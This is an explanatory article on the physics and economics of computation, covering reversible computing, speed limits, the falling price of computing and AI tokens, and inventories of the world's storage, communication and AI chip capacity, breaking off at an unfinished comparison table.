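A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to run the step backwards. Ordinary logic loses some of that information. For example, a NAND gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 1 could have come from any of three input pairs. Feynman described a reversible alternative with three inputs and three outputs. The first two inputs pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if they are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs, so no information is lost and the Landauer limit doesn't apply.

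Landauer thought a reversible computer would soon fill its memory with records of old steps. His colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts. The computer runs the calculation forwards, saves the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results without erasing them. This takes twice as long and still needs memory for the records until they are cleared. Other schemes use less memory but more steps. Feynman's general method turned 2<sup>n</sup> ordinary steps into 3<sup>n</sup> reversible ones, so about a thousand steps became 59,000, though he thought real programs could do much better.

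Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits also recover their electric charge. A normal chip connects a wire abruptly to a fixed voltage and loses ½CV<sup>2</sup> as heat, however slowly the program runs. (Here C is the total capacitance of the wire.) An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time T and later returns the charge to the power supply. If R is the circuit's resistance and T is much longer than RC, the loss is:

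E = (RC / T) × CV<sup>2</sup>

Switching an adiabatic gate ten times more slowly cuts this loss by a factor of ten. But leakage loss grows with time, so below some speed the total loss rises again. Thornton also points out that when an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it loses the full switching energy, not just kT ln 2. Avoiding erasure is therefore worthwhile in these circuits even though today's chips are far from the Landauer limit.

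Running reversible chips slowly saves energy but requires more hardware to do the same work in the same time. In Feynman's example, a machine that runs three times slower uses a third of the energy per calculation and a ninth of the power. Matching the original speed then takes three machines, which together use a third of the original power. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If reversible chips cost as much as an H100, replacing one fast chip with three slow ones would save about $2,000 in electricity and add $60,000 in hardware. The replacement makes sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to power, or if heat and power supply limit what a buyer can install.

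The circuits are also larger. Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and they need extra lines for intermediate results and several carefully timed power supplies. A reversible circuit can pass on most of its signal energy, so a strong, reliable signal need not produce much heat. But correcting an error means eventually erasing the record of what went wrong, which does produce heat, so a machine with frequent errors loses part of its advantage.

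About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, but none reached a commercially useful scale, according to DeBenedictis (2026) in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. He blames the inductors, which store the returned energy between cycles. Almost as much power flows into a reversible chip as into a conventional one, so even a modest loss in the inductor wipes out the saving. Feynman remarked in 1985 that inductors were very hard to build on silicon chips. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors and calculates that a single layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but that a high-end AI chip would need hundreds of layers.

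The most advanced prototype is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing. In May 2025 the company said early tests showed that its components could halve the electricity used for many computations (Kahn 2025, *Fortune*). When Vaire tested the chip that August, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. If efficiency doubles every 1.9 years, ordinary progress achieves the same saving in about one year. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the engineers kept the logic on the first chip simple, using shift registers and adders, because they had concentrated on the power supply.

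Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and FirstPrinciples cites theoretical efficiency gains of up to 4,000-fold. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's chips as still at the proof-of-concept stage in 2026. Design tools are also immature. Thornton found few automated tools for adiabatic circuits and none that optimized energy directly, so he built RENESIS. He expects the circuits to suit repetitive calculations better than general-purpose processors.

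### Energy and the speed of computation

Even a computer that wasted no energy would face a speed limit. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least a time πħ/2E to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If each logical operation requires such a change, then:

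operations per second ≤ 2E / πħ

The Margolus–Levitin theorem allows at most about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second for each joule of energy in a computer. Splitting the energy among many parallel gates doesn't raise the total, since each gate slows down in proportion. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this limit to all the energy in one kilogram of matter, given by E = mc<sup>2</sup>, and got 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

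E in this formula is the energy a computer contains, not the energy it uses up. A machine could in principle reuse the same joule indefinitely, so the bound does not limit operations per joule of electricity. The speed it allows is also far above that of any existing chip. For the energy of a present-day transistor switch, about a million times the Landauer limit, the minimum time is 6 × 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. Real transistors take about 10<sup>−10</sup> seconds, more than a billion times longer, because charge has to move through resistive materials.

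Researchers dispute whether the theorem limits computing speed at all. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) constructs theoretical quantum systems whose computing speed grows without bound relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. Jordan argues that deriving a real speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

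## How fast has the price of computation fallen?

The price of a standard computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, almost entirely after 1940. Since 2006, ordinary processors have become cheaper much more slowly, but the price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen by about 70 per cent a year. Buyers have used much of that gain to move to better models, so the average price they pay per token has fallen far less. For American businesses, that average rose for a time, peaking in March 2026.

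### From hand calculation to the microprocessor

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the computing power of 253 devices with that of a person using pencil and paper, which is set to 1. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has a computing power of about 1, and would take 278 hours to do a million units of computation.

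No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so the scale links several tests. Before about 1944, it uses addition time, because nearly all commercial machines could only add. (In a comparison published in 1909 by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with one of its machines worked six times as fast as a clerk without one.) For computers up to about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that also included memory, word length, and input and output time. Later machines are rated on sets of real programs, such as file compression and chess.

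Each machine's cost is its price spread over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year and a real interest rate of 10 per cent, plus operating costs. The table shows the median device of each period.

| Period | Cost of a million units (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| By hand | 458 |
| 1900–1939 | 92 |
| 1940s | 26 |
| 1960s | 0.034 |
| 1980s | 0.000047 |
| 2000–2006 | 0.00000000014 |

Calculating machines had cut the cost of computation only about 18-fold by the 1940s. The fall then sped up, most probably in 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data almost as well. From 1945 to 1980 the price fell by about 31 per cent a year, halving every 1.9 years. After 1980 it fell by about 47 per cent a year, halving every 13 months. Moore's law can't have started the rapid fall, since Moore made his observation two decades after it began. Wages rose over the same period, so measured in hours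 of labour, computation became 73 trillion times cheaper.

Chaining so many tests together could have introduced a large error. To check, Nordhaus had a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct test, and 410 billion times by the chained scale. The figures from before 1945 are much rougher, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, but a difference of that size hardly matters when the total change is a factor of seven trillion.

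Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, applied a similar approach to general-purpose processors (CPUs) up to 2022. Averaged across four benchmarks, the price of computation fell by 36 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 per cent a year over the next decade and only 3 per cent a year after 2015. (The paper prints base-10 logarithms as percentages, so its figures are smaller than these.) The price of computation on GPUs also fell more slowly after 2015, but still much faster than on CPUs.

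### Adjusting prices for quality

Suppose a shop replaces a $1,000 computer with one that costs $1,200 and is twice as fast. The price of the computer has risen by 20 per cent, but the price per unit of performance has fallen by 40 per cent. Quality adjustment means calculating the second figure. This is simple when a single number can measure what buyers want. When buyers care about several features, economists often use a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price.

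Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2018), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, did this for the machines that Amazon rents out over the internet. For each pair of neighbouring quarters they estimated:

ln P = α + Σ β<sub>k</sub>X<sub>k</sub> + δD + ε

P is the hourly price of a machine, the X<sub>k</sub> are features such as processor power and memory, and each β<sub>k</sub> is the effect of one feature on the price. D is 0 in the earlier quarter and 1 in the later one, α is a constant, and ε is the part of the price that the features don't explain. If δ is −0.1, a machine with unchanged features became about 10 per cent cheaper. Linking the quarterly changes gives a price index.

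From 2009 to 2016, the quality-adjusted price of Amazon's rented machines fell by about 7 per cent a year. The price of its database service fell by about 11 per cent a year, and the price of its storage by about 17 per cent. The storage estimate needed no regression to adjust for quality, because a terabyte is the same product from one year to the next.

The adjustment mattered most in early 2014, when Amazon withdrew most of its machines and offered much better ones at roughly similar posted prices. Rented machines got about 5 per cent cheaper a year before then and 10.5 per cent cheaper a year afterwards. Microsoft had just begun to post cloud prices, and Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon was responding to the competition. They had no sales figures, so a machine that hardly anyone rented counts as much as a popular one. They also left out discounts for customers who commit in advance.

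Different adjustments can give very different price histories. The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by about 17 per cent a year from 1969 to 2004, relative to prices in general. Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by about 40 per cent a year over almost the same period. Over 35 years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 70,000. One reason for the gap is that the government's index was based on a computer's components and did not measure performance. Another is that the processor is only part of a computer's price. In late 2005, an $809 Dell PC contained a $218 processor, and the disk drive, case and software had not become cheaper at the same pace. The government's index is closer to what an office pays to equip its staff, whereas Nordhaus's series is the better guide to the price of computation itself.

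### How better algorithms lower the price of a result

A user of AI wants an answer of a certain quality, and its cost has two parts:

cost of a result = FLOP per result × price per FLOP

If a better algorithm needs a third of the FLOP, the result costs a third as much, even if chip and electricity prices stay the same. In a mixture-of-experts design, for example, a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, which cuts the arithmetic per token 18-fold (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*).

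Most research on algorithmic progress concerns training, and estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach a given test score falls. Older analyses often assumed a threefold fall each year. A later reassessment in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Over three years, a threefold annual fall reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given capability by a factor of 27, and a tenfold annual fall reduces it by a factor of 1,000.

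Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, counting their error bars. The range is wide because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and because models soon reach the top of any one test. Some estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is plainly false. Comparing two OpenAI models avoids part of the problem. gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as the much older GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

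According to the reassessment in Epoch AI's newsletter, much of the gain that researchers had credited to algorithms may be due to better training data. Developers now filter their data heavily and train new models on text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. But someone had to train the larger model first, so such savings go mainly to developers who follow the leaders.

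Other gains depend on the scale of training. The newsletter cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although that is about 100,000 times the compute of the largest experiment. If the pattern holds, developers with small budgets get only a small part of the benefit, and measured progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. The newsletter's author, who does not speak for Epoch AI as a whole, thinks that both explanations matter but that neither fully accounts for the speed of progress.

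### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

Market prices show how much of this progress reaches buyers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) grouped language models by their benchmark scores and tracked the cheapest model in each group. For models at the level of GPT-4, the lowest price fell about a thousandfold in two years, halving about every two and a half months.

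In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found a slower fall in price of 71 per cent a year, or about twelvefold in two years. They used weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Their hedonic regression, similar to the one for Amazon's machines, holds capability, speed and several other features constant.

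The two results differ mainly because they track different models. The thousandfold fall follows the cheapest model at a given level, which may have few users, while Zhang and colleagues weighted each model by the tokens it processed. Open-source models cost almost 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar scores, yet closed models still handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. Some buyers may distrust the cheap models, or find them worse than their scores suggest. The thousandfold fall is therefore best read as the saving available to a buyer willing to use any model with the right score. The fall of 71 per cent a year is a better estimate of what typical buyers save, though OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than large companies with long contracts.

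Hardware explains only a small part of either fall. When a price drops by 71 per cent a year, buyers get 3.4 times as much for their money each year, whereas the energy efficiency of AI chips at 16-bit precision rose about 1.4-fold a year. Better algorithms and data, along with thinner profit margins, must account for much of the rest. Du attributes almost all of the fall in cost to technology other than hardware, but calculates that share as a residual, so it would also include any price cuts made to win customers.

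The quality-adjusted price fell because new models offered more for the same money or the same for less. Price cuts on models already on sale contributed hardly anything. In Zhang and colleagues' data, list prices changed from one week to the next in only 3.5 per cent of cases. An index that follows the same models over time, weighted by use, rises by about 11 per cent a year, so a statistical office that tracked only continuing products would have reported that AI was getting more expensive. The increase comes from two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which launched at promotional prices and whose prices rose in July 2025 and August 2026 respectively.

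### Why average prices fell much less

| Measure | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest GPT-4-level model (Demirer and colleagues) | two years | −97% |
| Price at constant quality (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024–2026 | −71% |
| Average price paid (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024–2026 | −17% |
| Same models over time, weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024–2026 | +11% |

The average price paid fell slowly because buyers kept moving to better models. If the price at constant quality falls to 29 per cent of its old level in a year and the average price paid falls only to 83 per cent, the typical token must be worth about 2.9 times as much at constant prices. Demirer and colleagues found the same behaviour in 2025, when the benchmark score of the model used for the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44, while the average price stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between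 about $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

Sellers made this easy by launching new models at the same price as the old ones. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, cost about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most buyers still didn't use the best model available. At the end of 2025, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, while the best scored above 0.7.

The prices of flagship models did not fall steadily. Du fitted a smooth decline to list prices from 2020 to 2026, but it explained only 3 per cent of the variation among these models. New models that reason at length before they answer often launched at much higher prices. The result is also partly due to Du's definition, which counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model that becomes cheap enough drops out of the group.

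### Price rises and cuts in 2026

The average price that American businesses paid reached $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026, then fell 41 per cent to 68 cents by September. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports these figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The average price for Anthropic's models jumped when it launched Fable 5 in March, and OpenAI's jumped when it launched Sol in July, but neither increase lasted.

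List prices and average prices can move in opposite directions. Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* describes a working paper which found that list prices for the strongest models had risen, while cheap cached tokens, which the model has already processed and can reuse, held spending down. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate and their share of a company's input rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the company's average price per input token falls by about half. The list price could then almost double before the company paid more per token.

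The fall after March also had several causes. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. Businesses also switched to cheaper models, and the strongest models' share of use fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. The 41 per cent drop therefore overstates how much cheaper any given model became. Between the start of August and early September, the average price fell by 38 per cent to 48 cents for OpenAI and by 22 per cent to 90 cents for Anthropic. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that Anthropic probably had some power to charge more, but that its advantage was shrinking.

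### How prices can rise while costs fall

A company with the best model can charge more than its costs justify until a rival catches up. Hardware prices can also rise above costs when capacity is scarce. Chip and memory factories take years to build, so the supply of computation is almost fixed in the short run. If demand jumps, the price has to rise until some buyers give up. With the constant-elasticity demand curve Q = k × P<sup>−ε</sup>, doubling k at a fixed quantity multiplies the price by 2<sup>1/ε</sup>. The price doubles if the elasticity ε is 1 and quadruples if it is 0.5. A new chip that computes at a lower cost won't prevent this while it is scarce, because its owner can rent it out at the same market price and keep the difference.

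A shortage of one component can have the same effect. Suppose memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost, and its price triples. The server then gets no cheaper even if every other part halves in price.

Something similar may have happened to processors before the current AI boom. On one of Coyle and Hampton's four benchmarks, which measures how fast a machine completes a single floating-point task, the price of computation rose by about 15 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. They suggest that growing demand from AI and other heavy computing contributed, and that the chip shortages after 2020 may have added to the increase. Such shortages usually end when high profits pay for new factories. Prices can then fall quickly, because production costs have kept falling during the shortage.

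## How much information can the world's machines store, send and process?

In 2007 the world's devices could store about 295 exabytes of information (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and people exchanged about 65 exabytes by phone and internet. General-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> instructions per second. Their capacity was doubling every year and a half, about twice as fast as storage or two-way communication. A more recent inventory covers only AI chips, whose combined capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

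### An inventory of sixty technologies

The 2007 figures come from *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 onwards. The technologies range from books, vinyl records and X-ray films to hard disks, mobile phones and supercomputers. For each one, Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices by the performance of each device, then added up the results. They used more than 1,100 sources, including postal records and statistics on paper production.

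They defined storage as keeping information for later retrieval, communication as moving it beyond the local area, and computation as transforming it according to instructions. Some technologies fit more than one definition. A DVD sent by post both stores and communicates information, but they counted it only as storage because nobody records how many DVDs people post.

| Activity | What the total measures | 2007 total | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time (years) |
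|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | installed capacity | 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> instructions per second | 58% | 1.5 |
| Two-way communication | actual use | 65 exabytes | 28% | 2.8 |
| Storage | installed capacity | 295 exabytes | 23% | 3.3 |
| Broadcasting | actual use | 1,900 exabytes | 6% | 12 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the storage and computing figures measure the most the machines could do, while the communication figures count only bits that reached a receiver (López and Hilbert, 2012, *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*). López and Hilbert had no worldwide data on how full people's disks were. A later paper, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012), revised the storage total to 309 exabytes and the growth rates to 61 per cent for computing,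 25 per cent for storage and 7 per cent for broadcasting.

Television accounted for well over 90 per cent of all communicated information, and only a quarter of broadcasting was digital in 2007. Storage went digital much faster. Digital storage overtook analogue in 2002, according to USC's *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), and made up 94 per cent of the total by 2007. In 1986 all the world's storage, including paper, could have held less than 1 per cent of the information people received that year. In 2007 it could have held 16 per cent of that year's information.

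The computing row leaves out most of the world's processors because it covers only general-purpose computers, which a user can direct to any task, such as PCs, phones and games consoles. Hilbert and López also estimated the capacity of three kinds of specialised chip: graphics processors, the microcontrollers inside cars and appliances, and the signal processors inside modems and cameras. With these included, the 2007 total was 1.96 × 10<sup>20</sup> instructions per second, and general-purpose computers supplied only 3 per cent of it, down from 41 per cent in 1986. The specialised chips' capacity grew by 86 per cent a year, doubling about every 13 months. From the late 1990s most of it was in graphics processors, which at the time mainly drew images on screens and later developed into today's AI chips.

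### Why compression changes the count

A disk's advertised size is the number of binary digits it can hold, each a 0 or a 1. The amount of information that fits into those digits depends on how well software compresses it. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon defined one bit of information as the amount that halves the receiver's uncertainty. A digit that the receiver could have predicted carries no information in this sense, and compression software removes such digits.

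Hilbert and López therefore converted all storage and communication into "optimally compressed bits", meaning the space the content would take up with the best compression methods of 2007. Video shows how much this matters. The best method in 2007 shrank video to a sixtieth of its original size. The common method in 1993 shrank it to a twentieth, and in 1986 people stored it uncompressed. One megabyte of disk space filled with video therefore held the following amounts of information, as Hilbert and López calculate:

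| Year | Compression of video | Information in one megabyte of disk space |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | none | 0.017 megabytes |
| 1993 | 20 to 1 | 0.33 megabytes |
| 2000 | 27 to 1 | 0.45 megabytes |
| 2007 | 60 to 1 | 1 megabyte |

Because of better compression, a disk could hold sixty times as much video in 2007 as a disk of the same size in 1986. The average gain was smaller, because text and sound compress less. An internet connection of a given speed carried about three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986, an improvement that would not show up in a count of hardware alone.

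The adjustment has weaknesses. Hilbert and López could not observe what was on people's disks, so they had to estimate the mix of text, images, sound and video. They also based "optimal" compression on what was optimal in 2007, and later methods compress video further. They did not find a way to make a similar correction for computing. A better algorithm can do the same task with fewer instructions, but nobody has statistics on which algorithms the world's computers run and how often. The growth rate of 58 per cent therefore covers hardware only and understates the growth in useful results.

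Information in Shannon's sense also has little to do with meaning. By this measure, one minute of television contains as much information as 7.75 million to 19 million written words, because describing every change on the screen takes far more bits than writing down what the presenter says. A Japanese government census of information flows had equated a minute of television with 1,320 words, and an American study that counted only the words someone could speak in that time equated it with 153.

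### Rival ways to count

Suppose someone films a birthday party and keeps both a 600-megabyte uncompressed video and a 10-megabyte compressed version. She sends the compressed version to nine relatives, who all save it. Together, they now store 700 megabytes. If all eleven copies were optimally compressed, they would take up 110 megabytes. Only 10 megabytes of that are unique, because every copy is of the same video. If everyone deletes the video a week later, the amount of stored data falls to zero, but the year's total of data created still includes all 700 megabytes.

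In their *How Much Information?* reports of 2000 and 2003, Peter Lyman, Hal Varian and their colleagues at Berkeley tried to count unique information. They estimated that the world produced 2 to 3 exabytes of new information in 1999. For 2000, Hilbert and López put storage capacity at 54 exabytes and communication at 1,150 exabytes.

The choice also changes which technology seems most important. Lyman and Varian found that the world's television stations made about 31 million hours of original programmes in 2002, or 69 petabytes (thousandths of an exabyte). Hilbert and López counted what 1.6 billion television sets displayed in 2000, which came to 1,113,000 petabytes, about 16,000 times as much. Telephone calls made up 97 per cent of new information flows in Lyman and Varian's figures, since almost every call is unique, while television made up well over 90 per cent in Hilbert and López's.

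Unique information is hard to define. Hilbert and López propose a thought experiment in which someone puts all the world's files on one enormous disk and compresses them together, so that any repeated song or paragraph takes up space only once. This kind of compression would greatly shrink one of their own figures, the estimate that the DNA in an adult's 60 trillion cells holds on the order of 10<sup>22</sup> bytes, far more than all the world's devices in 2007. They multiplied the size of a single genome (about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each) by the number of cells, but the copies are almost identical, and red blood cells, the most numerous kind, contain no genome at all. If the genome were stored only once, it would fit into 750 megabytes, about the capacity of a CD-ROM.

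The market research firm IDC counts data created, captured or copied during a year, in ordinary hardware bytes. Its 2008 report for the storage company EMC gave a total of 281 exabytes for 2007. The similarity to Hilbert and López's 295 exabytes is a coincidence, because IDC counted a year's flow of data, much of which nobody kept, while Hilbert and López estimated the storage capacity of all devices. The two measures have since diverged. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate than Installed Storage Capacity* (2021) put data creation in 2020 at 64.2 zettabytes (thousands of exabytes) and installed storage at 6.7 zettabytes. Less than 2 per cent of the new data was kept into 2021.

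If storage capacity had kept growing by 23 per cent a year from 295 exabytes, it would have reached about 4.4 zettabytes in 2020. That is two thirds of IDC's figure, which is in hardware bytes, so capacity seems to have grown at roughly the earlier rate or a little faster. Data creation is the least useful of these measures for estimating how many disks or data centres the world needs, because it includes video streams and sensor readings that are discarded within seconds.

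### What capacity shows about demand

From 1986 to 2007, people used general-purpose computers only 6 to 9 per cent of the time, when each machine is weighted by its capacity. These figures overstate the work done, because a computer counts as fully in use while someone reads an email on it. Supercomputers run almost all the time, so although they made up only 0.3 per cent of installed capacity, they accounted for about 4 per cent of capacity in use.

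The gap is wider for the internet. If every subscriber in 2007 had used the full advertised speed all day, the networks would have carried 13,600 exabytes over the year. If they had used it only for the 1.6 hours a day that people said they spent online, the total would have been 907 exabytes. The main networks actually carried about 68 exabytes. The unused capacity still has some value, because people pay for a fast connection so that pages load at once. But a forecaster who treated subscription speeds as demand for network equipment would overestimate that demand by a factor of about 200.

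Capacity can also exceed demand for years if investors overestimate it, as they did with optical fibre before the telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002. It can fall short too. In 2026 Epoch AI warned of a possible "compute crunch", in which the price of access to the best AI models rises because their use grows faster than the supply of hardware to run them.

An inventory contains no prices, and adding them from another source is risky. Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell by about 47 per cent a year after 1980. If the quantity grew by 58 per cent a year, spending would have changed by a factor of 1.58 × 0.53, or 0.84, each year. That 16 per cent annual fall would imply an elasticity of only about 0.7. But companies and households spent more and more on computers over these two decades. The most likely explanation is that the units don't match. New machines probably score higher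 on Nordhaus's performance scale than on a count of instructions, and his price is for computing power, not whole computers. Even with matching units, the calculation would mix the effect of lower prices with that of rising incomes and new uses. The inventory does show how fast the world added machines and which kinds it added, and its communication figures measure demand more closely because they record use.

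### How much a link can carry

Shannon also worked out how much information a noisy link can carry without errors:

C = B log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies that the link passes, in hertz), S is the power of the received signal and N is the power of the noise. An old telephone line has a bandwidth of about 3,000 hertz. If the signal is a thousand times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 3,000 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,001), or about 30,000 bits per second. Analogue modems eventually reached 33,600 bits per second, on lines a little better than this one.

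Extra bandwidth increases capacity much more than extra power does. Doubling a line's bandwidth doubles its capacity if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Doubling the signal power on the original line raises its capacity by only about 10 per cent, to 33,000 bits per second. Broadband engineers achieved far higher speeds on the same copper wires by using frequencies hundreds of times higher than those of the human voice.

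But a wider band also lets in more noise. Thermal noise at radio frequencies has a power of kT for each hertz of bandwidth, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. If the signal power S stays fixed while the bandwidth grows without limit, the capacity approaches S / (kT ln 2). Each bit must therefore arrive with at least kT ln 2 of energy, which is also the Landauer limit for erasing a bit.

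### Fibre, wireless and disks

Optical fibre offers very high bandwidth because the light it uses has a frequency of about 200 trillion hertz. But laboratory demonstrations show diminishing returns from a single ordinary core, the thin strand of glass that carries the light.

| Year and laboratory | Terabits per second through one core | Doubling time since the previous row (years) |
|---|---|---|
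| 1996, Fujitsu | 1.1 | |
| 2001, NEC | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| 2011, NEC | 101.7 | 3.1 |
| 2024, NICT | 402 | 6.6 |

The 2024 result came from an international team led by NICT, Japan's national communications laboratory. At that speed, one fibre could have carried all the two-way communication of 2007 in 15 days. Shannon's formula helps to explain why progress slowed. The team used 37.6 terahertz of bandwidth and sent separate signals in the two polarisations of light, so each polarisation carried about 5.3 bits per second for every hertz. That requires a signal at least 40 times as strong as the noise. Doubling the capacity within the same band would require a signal more than 1,600 times as strong as the noise. Engineers can't simply increase the laser power, because intense light changes the optical properties of the glass, which distorts the signal.

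Engineers can, however, put more cores into each fibre. In 2025 NICT and the manufacturer Sumitomo Electric sent 1,020 terabits per second over 1,808 kilometres through a 19-core fibre no thicker than a standard one. Each core carried about 54 terabits per second, far less than in the 2024 demonstration, but over a much longer distance. Shannon's limit applies to each core separately, so extra cores add capacity without exceeding it. But they also need more transmitters, amplifiers and receivers, so the cost per bit may not fall as fast as total capacity rises.

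Most of the gain in wireless capacity came from using the same frequencies in more places. Chandrasekhar, Andrews and Gatherer (2008), in *Femtocell Networks*, report that wireless capacity had doubled every 30 months for over a century and had grown about a millionfold since 1957. They attribute a factor of 25 to additional spectrum, 5 to dividing the spectrum into narrower slices, 5 to better ways of encoding signals and 1,600 to smaller cells (a cell is the area one base station serves). Fitting 1,600 times as many cells into the same area means shrinking the radius of each about 40-fold. This can continue as long as someone pays for more base stations and the cables that connect them. Higher frequencies can also add capacity. In 2024 researchers at University College London sent 938 gigabits per second by radio using frequencies from 5 to 150 gigahertz, but such high frequencies travel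 less far and pass poorly through walls.

Hard disk improvement has slowed as well. IBM's first hard disk, in 1956, stored about 2,000 bits per square inch, and current ones store more than a trillion. Density has therefore doubled at least 29 times in about seven decades, or at least once every two and a half years on average. The largest drive on sale in late 2010 held 3 terabytes, and in January 2025 Seagate announced one that holds 36. Capacity therefore doubled about every four years over that period, and part of the gain came from putting more platters into each drive.

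Heat is the main obstacle. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and thermal motion can flip a grain's magnetisation if the energy barrier is too low. The barrier must be roughly 60 kT for the magnetisation to last ten years. Smaller grains need a material that is harder to magnetise, but then the drive can't write to it. Seagate's newest drives solve this by heating each spot with a laser for about a nanosecond while writing.

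DNA is far denser. In *DNA Fountain Enables a Robust and Efficient Storage Architecture* (2017), Erlich and Zielinski stored data at 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, the world's entire 2007 storage would fit into 1.4 kilograms. But price limits storage much more than physical density does. Erlich and Zielinski paid $7,000 to make the DNA for a file of about 2 megabytes.

### Counting AI chips

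Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database is the closest thing to an up-to-date inventory of computing. Its method resembles Hilbert and López's. Epoch AI uses company reports, analysts' figures and news coverage to estimate how many chips each designer has delivered, then multiplies that number by each chip's maximum speed. The unit is one Nvidia H100, so a chip that does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second counts as 2.3 H100 equivalents.

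The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but that the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

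Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom supplies, rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to some 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents. The average chip shipped must therefore have been about 20 per cent faster.

When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips delivered in the past year make up 60 per cent of the total stock, and those from the past two years 84 per cent. Epoch AI therefore loses little accuracy by ignoring retired chips. The sales estimates are a larger source of error, typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

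Maximum speed is a poor measure of a chip's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. An agent has to keep track of a lot of earlier text, so memory and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic. Epoch AI developed an Inference Performance Index that takes these into account. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling every five and a half months. Total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, doubling every nine months. Both rates cover the same chip deliveries, but they differ because newer chips improved more in memory and connections than in arithmetic.

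| | Hilbert and López | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
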